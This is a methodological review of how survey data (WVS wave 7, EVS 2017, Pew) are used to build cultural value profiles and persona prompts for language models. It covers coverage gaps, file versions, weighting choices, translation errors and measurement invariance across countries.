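*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores models separately on each demographic group within one country. The researchers grouped the 2,012 Wave 7 respondents in Singapore by sex, age, ethnicity or religion, or by a pair of these, and kept the 98 groups with at least 30 members. They recorded each group's most common answer to up to 214 questions. Then they told models to answer as a typical Singaporean from that group, such as someone Chinese and Buddhist.

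On the 48 groups that Tan and colleagues set aside for testing, GPT-4.1 gave the most common answer 57.4 percent of the time. Seven small open models averaged 45.0 percent.

Some of the groups do differ. Women aged 35 and over most often said they worried "very much" about a war involving their country, while younger women and men of every age most often said "not much". Answers differed most between groups on religious questions, and least on questions about trust and membership of organisations.

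Overall, however, the groups' most common answers differ fairly little. Every group had the same most common answer on only 49 of the 214 questions, but disagreement on the rest was usually limited. Tan and colleagues score disagreement from 0 to 1, and the average over all the questions was 0.187. A ten-option question would score 0.25 if five of six age groups had the same most common answer and the sixth had another. Someone who ignored demographics and always gave Singapore's most common answer would therefore probably do better than GPT-4.1. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) includes this kind of baseline in its tests, along with statistical models that predict answers from the same demographic details the language model receives.

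Tan and colleagues next trained the seven open models on the answers of the other 50 groups. Average accuracy on the test groups rose from 45.0 to 62.4 percent. Sailor2-8B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, went from 35.6 to 72.0 percent, while Phi-4-mini gained only 2.9 points. Training also ended most refusals. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B had refused to say how justifiable any of the 98 groups considered homosexuality.

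The test groups were new combinations, such as ethnicity with religion, but the test does not establish Tan and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to put a persona together from its parts. The questions were the same in training and testing, and the groups overlapped heavily. Of the 525 Buddhists whose answers were in the training data, 517 were Chinese, so a model that had learned the answers for "Buddhist" hardly needed to combine anything to answer for "Chinese Buddhist". The training plainly taught the models how Singaporeans answer these questions, but it may have taught them much less about how ethnicity and religion interact.

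The gains were also small when the models wrote a free response instead of a number. Another language model judged which response fitted the group's values better, and the trained models' win rate against GPT-4.1 rose by 2.2 percentage points on average.

Before training, the open models were more accurate for personas who were young, male, Chinese or Christian. They gave the most common answer 48.9 percent of the time for Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24, but 38.1 percent of the time for Malays aged 35 to 44. Training narrowed such gaps. On average, the worst group's accuracy was 24.0 percent below the best group's before training and 17.9 percent below it afterwards.

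The gap in error size, however, widened. The smallest group error was 28.0 percent below the largest before training and 33.6 percent below it afterwards. Tan and colleagues interpret this as growing unfairness, but the result depends on measuring the gap as a proportion. Across the groups defined by age and ethnicity, the absolute difference between the largest and smallest average errors fell slightly, from 0.081 to 0.070 of the scale. The proportional gap grew because the errors themselves fell faster. Every one of these groups had smaller errors after training, though Malays aged 55 to 64 still had the largest.

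### Personas that choose their own demographics

Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, went in the opposite direction, from values to demographics. They defined ten variables based on the WVS, including religiosity, trust, national pride and views on gender equality, each with two to four levels. For each of the 93,312 possible combinations, gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote a profile of a matching person. The model then took on each persona, chose its continent, settlement type and education level, and answered the 36 probe questions.

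Greco and colleagues sorted the personas into the groups of the probe set and compared each group's answers with the human answers. The score, one minus the average distance, was 0.792 with all groups weighted equally and 0.809 with larger groups weighted more. Two other models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.780 and 0.782 with equal weights. They describe this as strong overall alignment.

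A score of 0.792 means an average distance of 0.208. This isn't comparable with the even split's better result of 0.17 in the 2024 test, because Greco and colleagues compared each group with only five human answers per question, and with so few answers, chance alone increases the distance. A fair comparison would score an even split on the same groups.

The model also distributed the personas very unevenly across groups. Thirty-five percent were city-dwelling Europeans with tertiary education, while only one persona lived in urban Oceania and had primary schooling or less. Almost 99 percent of all the personas were in their thirties or forties.

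A deeper problem is that the personas use every combination of values exactly once, and real people's values are not distributed that way. Half of the personas believe that most people can be trusted. In the probe set, an even split on the trust question is 0.29 away from the human answers, which means that about 79 percent of respondents chose the same one of the two options. A model that answers in character for every persona cannot reproduce that majority overall. Greco and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations may be rare or implausible, and they suggest reweighting them in future work. Their results show that a model can turn stated values into varied answers, but they are weak evidence about whether it knows which values go with which demographics.

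### What demographics tell a model about a group

These studies suggest that demographic details help a model find the majority view when a group has a clear one, but help much less in predicting how the rest of the group divides. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave models eleven details about a person, including income, occupation and religion, and asked them to predict the person's answers to 16 WVS questions. GPT-4o was right 48.5 percent of the time, and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on such examples, was right 48.6 percent of the time. Six of the other seven models scored between 45 and 48 percent.

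Models of very different sizes had similar results, which may mean they were near the limit of what can be predicted from the eleven details. Accuracy was much lower on questions where people disagree more, with a correlation of −0.857. Some of that drop is unavoidable when a model gives a single answer.

Zhu and colleagues removed cases where people with the same eleven demographic attributes answered a question differently. This made answers look more predictable than they are, but perhaps not by much. Only about a third of the samples shared a profile with anyone else, so most of the remaining groups contained just one person and couldn't include conflicting answers.

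Adding more details does not reliably help. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Align*, described groups in 14 countries by up to four traits besides the country: gender, education, urban or rural residence, and marital status. Their score is one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, times 100. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 81.3 with one trait and 80.6 with all four. The extra traits may not have caused the drop, since narrower groups have fewer respondents and are therefore harder to match.

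One reason may be that the same trait matters in different ways in different places. In the survey data, education made the most difference to views on migration in Australia, while in India the biggest factor was whether people lived in a town or the countryside. A model that has learned one country's pattern can exaggerate a trait's effect elsewhere, miss it, or get its direction wrong, errors that Luo and colleagues call stereotyping, erasure and flipped signs. They trained Llama on each group's most common answer and on the differences between groups, such as how married and unmarried people's answers differ when their other traits are the same. With all four traits, the score rose to 85.4. SimLLM, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on survey data without matching those differences, had already reached 83.8, so more than half of the improvement did not require matching them.

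Even a model that used every trait correctly would give the same prediction for everyone with the same traits. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports this limit in an American health and nutrition survey, where models could estimate population averages after calibration but could not tell apart people with identical demographic profiles. Two married women of the same age, faith and schooling in the same Jordanian town may disagree about divorce, but a prompt listing only those facts would be identical for both.

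## Which countries, groups and years the surveys cover

Building a country's value profile from survey data requires answers from people in that country. For much of the world, those answers are old or incomplete, and the latest published waves have none from several countries with more than 50 million people.

### More countries or more questions

Researchers can work with the WVS, the EVS or the joint file that combines them. GESIS gives their sizes:

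| File | Countries and territories | Respondents | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS wave 7 | 66 | 97,220 | 613 |
| EVS 2017 | 36 | 59,438 | 474 |
| Joint EVS/WVS | 92 | 156,658 | 231 |

The joint file covers 26 more countries than the WVS but has over 60 percent fewer columns, because it keeps only what the two questionnaires share. France took part only in the EVS and Japan only in the WVS, so researchers can compare them only on the shared questions. Jiang and colleagues turned 253 questions into value statements, which is more than the total number of columns in the joint file, so no French respondent could have the same full profile.

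Only four of the 92 countries and territories are in sub-Saharan Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, with over 100 million people, is missing, and so are Tanzania, South Africa, Sudan and Algeria. The joint file also has no data from Saudi Arabia or the other Gulf monarchies, or from Afghanistan, Nepal or Sri Lanka. Missing European countries include Belgium and Ireland. According to *EVS in a nutshell* by FORS, the centre that runs the EVS in Switzerland, the number of participating countries fell from 47 in 2008 to 37 in 2017, though GESIS counts 36 for 2017.

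The gaps exist partly because each WVS investigator has to raise the funds for the national survey, so countries with little research funding are probably more likely to be missing. In a call for new investigators, the World Values Survey (2025) said it most needed them in Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East.

Older waves can fill some gaps. The World Values Survey (WVS) time series includes South Africa, Saudi Arabia, Tanzania, Uganda and Rwanda, and IHSN's survey catalogue entry *World Values Survey 2010-2014* lists Algeria, Ghana and Haiti in wave 6. The European Values Study (EVS) counts 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories in the combined WVS and EVS series since 1981. The Center for Political Studies says the WVS has covered countries with almost 90 percent of the world's population, but that figure combines all waves, so a country counts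 even if its only survey was decades ago.

Some of the early samples were also unbalanced. According to IHSN, those from China, India and Nigeria had too few rural and illiterate people, and the South African surveys of 1981 and 1990 included about as many white people as Black people. Weighting can correct the proportions but can't supply the views of people the interviewers never reached.

Pew covers fewer countries but has much newer data. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, conducted between February and May 2026. Five of the places surveyed are not in the joint file: Ghana, Israel, South Africa, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Pew was unable to survey in Gaza. The survey also did not include China, Russia or any Arab country, apart from the Palestinian territories.

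Because the list of countries changes, trends are based on a smaller group. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) uses the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023. Eight are in Europe, and India is not included.

### Countries with missing questions

A country can be in a survey's data file and still lack data on a question a researcher needs. Nguyen and Ahmad placed only the 88 countries with all ten measures on the Inglehart-Welzel map, whereas an earlier study by Tao and colleagues, from 2024, used 107. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the difference mainly to missing items in several European countries, because their rule excluded a country for even one missing item.

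Dropping countries also shifts those that remain, because positions on the map are relative to the average country. If the excluded European countries are more self-expressive than most, the average falls and every other country moves to the right. A language model would move too, even if its answers stayed the same. The effect may be small. Nguyen and Ahmad place GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18), close to the average of (3.35, 0.50) that Tao and colleagues reported for five GPT models, although the comparison is loose because the models differ.

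Surveys sometimes leave out politically sensitive questions in some countries. In its 2026 survey, the Pew Research Center did not ask about political ideology in eight places, including Pakistan, India and Kenya. A profile of a Pakistani based on that survey can't place that person on a left-right scale. If a developer's template requires a placement, the developer or the model will have to make it up.

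### India and the version of the file

The WVS released wave 7 in several versions, and the differences matter most for India. The World Values Survey's description of version 5.0.0, from 2022, lists 64 countries and territories, without India or Uzbekistan. The European Values Study confirms that the final update, in April 2024, added Indian interviews from 2023 and Uzbek ones from 2022. A benchmark built on version 5.0 therefore has no wave 7 respondents from India, the world's most populous country.

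The joint file that includes India is also called version 5.0.0, but it dates from June 2024 and draws on version 6.0.0 of the WVS file, according to GESIS. "Version 5" can therefore mean a file with India or one without.

Several well-known datasets predate the update or appear to use older data. GlobalOpinionQA came out in 2023, so any Indian percentages in it must come from Pew. WorldValuesBench and the dataset of Jiang and colleagues each have about 93,280 respondents, almost 4,000 fewer than the final file. This suggests they used an earlier version, although other exclusions could explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues worked with all 66 countries and territories, and Wedgwood and colleagues tested their models on India, so both had the newer data. Older versions are also still in circulation. For example, IHSN's *Equilibration weight-1000 (S018)* (2024), a catalogue page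 from August 2024 for the Philippine data, still describes version 5.0.

The final file only partly fills the Indian gap. GESIS reports that the interviews took place only in Hindi, between 5 June and 2 July 2023, whereas Pew interviewed Indians in 12 languages in 2025. The WVS sample has no one who speaks only Tamil, Bengali or Telugu, so a profile drawn from it describes Hindi-speaking Indians.

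### Who is missing within a country

A typical national sample of 1,200 people would include about 24 members of a minority that makes up 2 percent of the population. Even if those 24 were a simple random sample of the minority, a percentage based on their answers would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Tan and colleagues required at least 30 people per group in their Singapore study, and even that minimum rules out many small minorities.

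The number of interviews can overstate a survey's precision. Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025) reports 1,049 interviews in Kenya with a design effect of 2.44, which makes them about as precise as a simple random sample of 430. In India, 3,545 interviews with a design effect of 3.20 are about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,108. The Indian survey included extra interviews in Muslim-majority districts, which improve the estimates for Muslims but make the weights more uneven.

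Surveys can also leave out whole regions. Pew's 2025 survey of Nigeria excluded the states of Adamawa, Borno and Yobe for security reasons. The Turkish survey left out areas hit by the 2023 earthquake, and the Indian one left out Manipur, Meghalaya, Mizoram, Nagaland, Sikkim and two island territories. People in these places often differ from the rest of the country. For example, most people in Meghalaya, Mizoram and Nagaland are Christian, and most in Borno and Yobe are Muslim. Answers can vary greatly by religion. In 2026, Wike and colleagues found that 87 percent of Nigerian Christians had confidence in Donald Trump, against 33 percent of Nigerian Muslims.

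The surveys also exclude people who don't speak the interview language. The rules still allow interviews in a single language in many countries. According to GESIS, wave 7 interviews were only in English in the United States, Turkish in Turkey, Spanish in Peru and Urdu in Pakistan. They therefore missed Americans who speak only Spanish and Kurds who speak no Turkish. Migrants count as part of the population if they have lived in a private household for six months, but recent arrivals are the least likely to speak the interview language, and many live in hostels or other shared housing. The Norwegian EVS team offered interviews in Polish, but surveys rarely offer languages spoken mainly by immigrants.

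Surveys also miss people who decline to take part. Pew draws its American respondents from a standing panel, and 87 percent of the panelists it invited in March 2026 responded. The response rate was 3 percent if you include everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it. Weights can make that 3 percent match the population in age and education, but they can't fully correct for whatever makes some people more willing to answer surveys.

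Some teams now take larger samples to reach smaller groups. Alexander's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, the report on a South African project funded in 2022, describes wave 8 interviews in seven languages with 4,000 people, roughly three times the usual WVS sample. King's College London's *Major new project to investigate how values are shifting across Europe* (2026) announces extra interviews in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

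Most of the interviews in China, Iran and Vietnam took place face to face, and respondents there have reason to be careful about what they tell a stranger about their government. A larger sample would not correct any bias this causes. The WVS found unusually high trust in institutions in China, but some of it may reflect caution, and researchers can't tell how much from the answers alone. A model trained on these answers learns what people in China tell interviewers, and a developer who calls the result "Chinese values" assumes that they say the same in private.

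There are also few other sources on China to check against. The *Chinese Public Opinion Survey*, which the American research organisation NORC ran from March to September 2025, notes that recent and trustworthy evidence on Chinese views is limited and that research in the country is difficult.

### How old the answers are

Interviewing for wave 7 ended before 2020 in 39 of the 66 countries and territories, so those answers are now between about seven and almost ten years old. The Chinese answers date from 2018 and the American ones from the spring of 2017.

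Since they were surveyed, some countries have been through events that might change people's values. Fieldwork in Myanmar ended in March 2020, less than a year before the military coup. Both Ukrainian surveys took place in 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion, so a profile based on them describes a Ukrainian who has not lived through it. The importance of religion may have changed little, but trust in the army or willingness to fight for the country could be very different.

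Opinion on current affairs goes out of date much faster. The share of Canadians who told Pew that the United States was a reliable partner fell from 83 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2026, according to Wike and colleagues. Among Nigerian Muslims, confidence in Trump fell by 41 points in one year. GlobalOpinionQA has no column for the survey year, so someone using it could give a model an outdated figure without knowing.

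Wave 8 of the WVS started in Canada and Thailand in early 2024. By January 2025, the organisation had 17 more surveys running or about to start and was aiming for over 80 countries. Teams in other countries, including Germany and Mexico, were still looking for funding. The interviews in South Africa took place between October and December 2024 and will fill one of the largest gaps in wave 7. World Values Survey Indonesia's *World Values Survey 8* reports that a university team has also carried out the survey in Indonesia. Wave 8 was originally due to finish in 2026, but Alexander now gives the end of 2028.

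Wave 8 data for individual countries are coming out before the international file. In Greece, the research organisation diaNEOsis finished its interviews in April 2025 and published the national results that July. As of April 2026, the World Values Survey's website listed no international file for wave 8. National investigators can use the new data before the public release, so some academic papers may draw on wave 8 before developers can.

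The EVS is at an earlier stage. The first country began interviewing in December 2025 and others followed during 2026, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*. King's College London expects British results early in 2027. In November 2026, the EVS still described its data as covering 1981 to 2020. For the previous wave, interviewing started in September 2017, the first partial file appeared in December 2018 and the final one in May 2022, according to the EVS release record. At the same pace, the first new file would arrive around March 2027 and the last in 2030, but this wave may be quicker because the pandemic delayed the previous one. Until then, the latest international microdata on values are from WVS wave 7 and EVS 2017.

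In the new files, covering more countries will still mean including fewer questions. The European Values Study and World Values Survey Association's *Cooperation agreement*, signed in 2023, plans one file for Europe, one for the rest of the world, and a joint file limited to the common core and background details. It also encourages European teams to give half their sample the full EVS questionnaire and the other half the full WVS one, with at least 1,200 people in each half. A country that did this would have national percentages for every question in both surveys. But no respondent would have answered both questionnaires, so researchers couldn't observe how answers to EVS-only questions relate to answers to WVS-only questions.

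Changes in method will complicate comparisons over time. Switzerland, for example, used both face-to-face and online interviews in 2017 but is using only an online questionnaire in 2026. If the Swiss appear to have become more tolerant of abortion or less religious, part of the change could come from answering without an interviewer present.

### Standing in for a missing country

A developer who needs a profile for a country with no data can use a neighbour's answers, an average for the continent or the model's own estimate. We can check how wrong the first two can be by treating a country in Pew's 2026 survey as missing, estimating its answer from other countries and comparing the estimate with the real one. The figures below, from Wike and colleagues, are the shares of respondents who have confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs.

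| Country treated as missing | Substitute | Estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Germany | 16% | 15% |
| Malaysia | Indonesia | 20% | 13% |
| Pakistan | India | 39% | 12% |
| South Africa | Average of Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria | 61% | 26% |

Germany would have been an excellent substitute for the Netherlands, but the African average is 35 points too high for South Africa. This is a hard test because views of an American president depend on current politics, and neighbouring countries may be more alike on religion or family life. Without data from the missing country, though, a developer can't tell how well a substitute will work.

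Averages for a continent also depend on which countries took part. Four of the eight African countries in Wave 7 (Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia) are in North Africa. If each country counts equally, half of the African average comes from North Africa, although the great majority of Africans live south of the Sahara. Using this average for the Congo would make the Congolese look more like Egyptians than they probably are.

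Letting the model guess avoids choosing a substitute, but the guess may be a stereotype. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested badly misjudged Russian views on sex outside marriage, even though much has been written about Russia. Errors could well be larger for countries with less training text, and these countries often lack a survey that would reveal the errors.

Developers can test any of these methods by withholding the data for a surveyed country, as researchers have done with fine-tuned models. The result is likely to be too optimistic, because countries with surveys tend to be richer, safer and better documented than those without. A method that works for Chile in such a test may do much worse for Sudan. Developers should at least label a profile based on a substitute, so that users don't assume it comes from interviews in that country.

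### Counting countries or counting people

Anyone who combines countries into a regional or world average also has to decide how much weight to give each one. Pooling the rows gives more weight to countries where more people were interviewed. In the joint file, the ten countries that ran both surveys have two samples each, and nearly all of them are in Europe, so pooling gives Europe extra weight.

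The WVS files include two sets of weights that adjust how much each country counts. One makes every country count as 1,000 people, so each of the Philippines' 1,200 respondents gets a weight of 0.83. The other reflects population. IHSN's *Population size weight (PWGHT)* (2023) shows that each of Egypt's 1,200 respondents stands for about 82,017 people, while IHSN's page for Chile shows that each of its 1,000 respondents stands for 18,730.

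Suppose 90 percent of Egyptians and 30 percent of Chileans agree with a statement. Pooling the rows gives an average of 63 percent, and weighting the two countries equally gives 60 percent. Weighting them by population gives 80 percent, because Egypt then has 84 percent of the weight.

The Egyptian weights add up to 98.4 million, roughly the country's whole population in 2018, including children. *Population Weight*, from the QoG Institute, a Swedish research institute that publishes data on government, instead divides the number of adults by the sample size. That fits a survey of adults better, because counting children gives more influence to countries with young populations.

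The right weights depend on the purpose. Population weights make sense for a model meant to reflect the average person in a region, and the QoG Institute warns that leaving them out usually gives small countries too much influence. They are a poor choice for checking whether a model works in every country, because good results in a few large countries can hide failures in dozens of small ones. Pew's 36-country median for confidence in Trump, 23 percent, gives Singapore the same weight as India, where the figure was 39 percent.

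Population weights also magnify any weakness in the data from large countries. India is one of 66 countries in the WVS file, so adding it changes an equally weighted world average only slightly. Weighting by population makes India and China the two largest influences on the average, which then depends heavily on people interviewed in Hindi during four weeks in 2023.

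## Translation and the comparability of questions across countries

People in different countries answer the same survey question in dozens of languages. If two translations differ in meaning, people with the same opinion may answer differently, and value profiles based on their answers can reflect the difference in translation. Developers also usually write the profiles from the English version of the questionnaire, which many respondents never heard, so the wording of a profile may not match the question those respondents answered.

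### From the English master to the interview

For each wave of the WVS, an international team of social scientists writes a master questionnaire in English. According to the WVS, each national team in wave 7 had to translate it into every language spoken by at least 15 percent of the population. Liu and colleagues say the rule applied to first languages, and they count more than 50 translations. According to a later WVS record, the master questionnaire also came in Arabic, Russian and Spanish, and every translation had to pass several rounds of checks before interviewing could start.

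The WVS's 15 percent threshold for translation is high. The Afrobarometer, the Asian Barometer and the European Social Survey require a translation for any language group likely to make up 5 percent of the sample, according to Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) in *Translation*, a chapter of guidelines for cross-national surveys. Under the WVS rule, a country need not provide a questionnaire in a language that 12 percent of its people speak. Those people may drop out of the survey or answer in a second language, or the interviewer may translate on the spot.

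In *The Effects of Questionnaire Translation on Demographic Data and Analysis*, Weinreb and Sana (2009) studied a 1998 Kenyan demographic and health survey in which interviewers improvised the translation in 23 percent of interviews. The effect on single variables was moderate, but it grew when the researchers analysed several variables together. The survey was about demography, not values, so the size of the effect may differ in values surveys. The finding still matters for value profiles because they depend on how a person's answers relate to one another.

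The guidelines recommend team translation, which the European Values Study (EVS) used in 2017. The EVS's *The TRAPD method for survey translation* explains that two or more translators first work independently. They then meet with a reviewer to agree on one version, and an adjudicator compares it with the master questionnaire. Many countries test the result on a small group, and the team documents every step. Having more than one draft makes it harder to assume that only one translation is right.

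Mohler and colleagues no longer recommend the older method of back-translation, in which a second translator turns the text back into English for comparison with the original. A word-for-word translation can easily pass that test and still confuse respondents. They also advise translating from the source questionnaire and never from another translation, which a WVS team does when it starts from the Russian or Arabic master.

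For questions that appeared in an earlier wave, both surveys generally keep the existing translation. The EVS reviews and pretests the old wording but does not retranslate the question. Keeping the old wording protects comparisons over time, since a new wording could shift the answers by itself, but it can also preserve a translation mistake for decades.

Other differences between countries are deliberate. Footnotes in the World Values Survey's wave 7 master questionnaire require national teams to adapt some questions. In the question about confidence in "[churches]", teams substitute the relevant term, such as mosque or temple. In another, they replace the European Union with a suitable regional body, such as the African Union or the Arab League. Whatever wording a team uses, the answers go into the same columns, Q64 for the first question and Q82 for the second. A developer who turns them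 into text without reading the footnotes could wrongly report a Jordanian's confidence in mosques as confidence in churches.

In *"Church attendance" question in WVS-5* (2016), the survey researcher Maksim Rudnev describes a similar case from wave 5. A note in the questionnaire provides for a different question about religious attendance in "Islamic societies", and the data file stores both versions as one variable. Rudnev takes the different question as an attempt to allow for the fact that Islam does not require women to go to the mosque. It may make the measure of religiosity fairer, but a developer cannot tell from the variable alone which question a person answered.

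### When the wording changed and the answers followed

According to the WVS, 99 percent of Vietnamese respondents favoured army rule in 2001, but only about a third did so in the next wave. The sociologist Charles Kurzman (2014), in an article on the political science site Good Authority, traced this and several similar swings to the translations. The table gives the wording in English. All rows concern "having the army rule" except the last, which concerns unselfishness as a quality children should learn at home.

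| Country | Earlier wording | In favour | Later wording | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | The role of the military (2001) | 99% | Not found (2006) | about 33% |
| Iran | Strong government (2000) | about 83% | Military government (2007) | about 33% |
| Albania | Having military rules (1998) | about 83% | Having a military regime (2002) | about 13% |
| Indonesia | Having clear rules concerning the armed forces (2001) | 96% | The same without "clear" (2006) | 95% |
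| Jordan | Army rule (2001) | 59% | Army rule (2007) | 74% |
| Peru | Thinking of others, altruism (1996) | 16% | Solidarity (2001) | 50% |

Kurzman could not find the Vietnamese questionnaire from 2006, so the corrected translation that year is an inference, but the other Vietnamese answers support it. In 2001, the survey also seems to have asked about the "role" of a strong leader, of experts and of a democratic system, and nearly everyone approved of all of them. By 2006, support had fallen from 99 to 9 percent for the strong leader and from 98 to 33 percent for the experts, while support for democracy stayed above 90 percent. It is much more likely that people in 2001 were saying that soldiers, leaders and experts have a role to play than that the Vietnamese public approved of four competing systems of government and then rejected three of them within five years.

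The Indonesian error is more worrying for anyone building profiles because it is harder to detect. A developer could find the Vietnamese error by looking for sudden jumps between waves. That check would miss the Indonesian one, because the survey asked about rules for the armed forces both times and the results were almost the same. In Jordan the translation was straightforward, so the high support for army rule there is probably real.

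For some countries, researchers cannot tell whether a change in wording contributed to a change in answers. Approval of military rule in Pakistan dropped from 40 percent in 1997 to 4 percent in 2001, after a coup, but Kurzman could not find the questionnaires online to check whether the wording had also changed.

Smaller shifts of meaning are harder to detect. The political scientist Jon Mellon, whose work Kurzman reports, compared nine translations of "a society in which ideas count more than money", an option still in the wave 7 questionnaire. The Polish and Russian versions say "ideals", and the Chinese one uses a word closer to "spirit". These words may express the intended thought better than a literal translation would, but they give respondents a slightly different option. Careful procedures do not prevent all such problems. A researcher who compared the German version of the 2006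 WVS questionnaire with the English original still found biased wording.

The translation of answer labels can also affect responses. Villar (2009), in *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys*, used International Social Survey Programme data from more than 40 countries. On five-point scales, some translations rendered "agree" and "disagree" as something like "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree". Respondents who saw these weaker labels chose the ends of the scale more often, presumably because "somewhat" was too mild. In a second analysis, the weaker labels also made the answer options less useful for measuring attitudes to working women. Nine questions in wave 7 of the WVS use a five-point agreement scale, including one on whether men should have more right than women to scarce jobs. A high share of "agree strongly" answers in a country may therefore reflect stronger opinions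 or only a weaker translation of "agree".

### The second translation

Suppose a developer builds a profile from a Vietnamese respondent in the 2001 file who gave army rule the top rating. Following the English codebook, the developer writes the answer as "Having the army rule is a very good way of governing this country." The respondent had probably approved of the military's role without expressing a view on who should govern. The profile now contains an extreme opinion in fluent English, with nothing to indicate that the respondent may not have held it.

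Most value statements are less misleading than this, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever someone answers in Arabic and appears in a profile in English. The developer uses the English source text that the national team translated, rather than a translation of what the person heard, so readers can't see any of the choices the translators made.

Even the English wording can vary. One of the ten questions used to construct the Inglehart-Welzel map asks about happiness. In wave 7, its second-happiest answer is "rather happy", but Nguyen and Ahmad gave their models a version with "quite happy". Readers may disagree about whether "quite happy" is happier than "rather happy".

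Questioning a model in other languages requires a further translation. For GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues relied on the model's own translations because human ones did not exist for all the questions. To check its translation ability, they had it translate a standard set of test sentences and calculated BLEU scores, which measure how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. Co-authors who were native speakers also rated 100 translated questions from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

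| Language | BLEU score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 36.78 | 4.84 |
| Turkish | 33.68 | 4.88 |
| Chinese | 31.68 | 4.62 |

The high ratings show that the translations were good, but not that the model received the same question respondents had heard. An excellent new translation of "having the army rule" would have been quite different from the 2001 Vietnamese question. Such differences may explain a little of the gap between a model's answers in a language and those of its speakers, but they are unlikely to explain most of it, because serious translation errors are probably rare.

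*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, instead had people translate the questions, with particular care to keep religious terms consistent. This should avoid the cruder errors of machine translation, but it still produces a new text. Liu and colleagues came closer to the survey by using the WVS's own translations. They used GPT-4 only to translate the instructions around the questions, and checked the results by hand.

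The choice between an official and a new translation can affect the results. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) put the 62 questions of the Political Compass, an online test of political views, to models in Spanish and French. When DeepL translations replaced the official ones, the broad differences between languages remained, but six shifts that were not robust with the official translations became robust. A result for one model in one language may therefore partly reflect the translation used.

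A developer can avoid much of this by storing the original wording next to each English value statement and having a native speaker compare the two. The WVS posts most of its local-language questionnaires online, according to Kurzman. In 2014, Pew, the source of most questions in GlobalOpinionQA, did not make its local-language questionnaires widely available.

### What it means for answers to be comparable

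A perfect translation would still not guarantee that answers mean the same thing everywhere. Two people may understand a question alike but use the scale differently. Survey researchers therefore distinguish a person's value, which nobody can observe, from the answer that the person gives. A simple model connects the two:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The intercept is the expected answer from someone who scores zero on the value. The loading is how much the expected answer rises for each extra point on the value. The error covers everything else, such as a misheard word or a bad mood, and averages out over many people. Measurement invariance means the intercept and the loading are the same in every country, so people with the same score on the value give the same answer on average.

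Imagine a value called acceptance of personal choice, which runs from 0 to 10, and a question about whether divorce is justifiable, with answers from 1 to 10. In countries A and B the average person has a value of 5, and in both the loading is 0.6. The intercept is 3 in country A, but only 1.5 in country B, where the word for "justifiable" sounds closer to "praiseworthy". The average answers are then

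country A: 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6

country B: 1.5 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.5

Country B looks more traditional than country A, although people in both hold the same value. A researcher who applied country A's intercept to country B would calculate a value of (4.5 − 3) / 0.6 = 2.5, half the true figure. Interviewing more people would not correct the error, because the difference in intercepts affects everyone in the country and does not average out.

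Researchers can test whether answers are comparable across countries only if several questions measure the same value. *How Harmful are Survey Translations?* (Davidov and De Beuckelaer, 2010) describes three levels of invariance, each allowing more comparisons than the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect the value | Whether the value has the same basic structure |
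| Metric | Also the loadings | How the value relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Countries' average levels |

To test for invariance, researchers first fit the model to all countries with the loadings and intercepts free to differ. They then force the loadings to be equal across countries, and after that the intercepts. If either step makes the model fit the data much worse, they reject that level of invariance. Some accept partial invariance, which requires equality for only two questions per value.

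Scalar invariance is rare when countries use different languages. Davidov and De Beuckelaer discuss an earlier study of employees at one multinational company, which found scalar invariance across Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, but never in groups of countries with more than one language. They tested 21 questions about basic values from the European Social Survey and also found that countries were more comparable when they shared a language. Translation is an obvious explanation, but these results cannot show how much of the difference it accounts for, because countries that share a language, such as Germany and Austria, have much else in common.

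### Habits of answering

Response styles, or people's habits in answering survey questions, can also shift a country's intercept. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, some prefer the ends of a scale, and others stay near the middle.

Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, imagines two countries where nearly everyone is equally favourable to something. On a four-point scale, their answers should be a mixture of 3s and 4s, with an average of about 3.5. If people in one country like extreme answers and people in the other avoid them, the first country's average moves towards 4 and the second's towards 3. The countries could end up almost a full point apart on a scale with a range of three points. This is the extreme case, and Sokolov notes that studies often find only small differences between countries in average response style.

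A habit of agreeing matters most when agreement expresses the same view on every question about a topic. In the World Values Survey's wave 7 master questionnaire, respondents can agree that men make better political leaders, that men make better business executives, that university matters more for a boy than for a girl, and that men should have more right to scarce jobs. Someone who agrees with everything will appear to hold strongly traditional views about women. The same questionnaire asks whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, where agreement is the liberal answer. A person who strongly agrees with all five statements may hold that combination of views, but a developer should suspect a habit of agreeing before turning the answers into five confident value statements.

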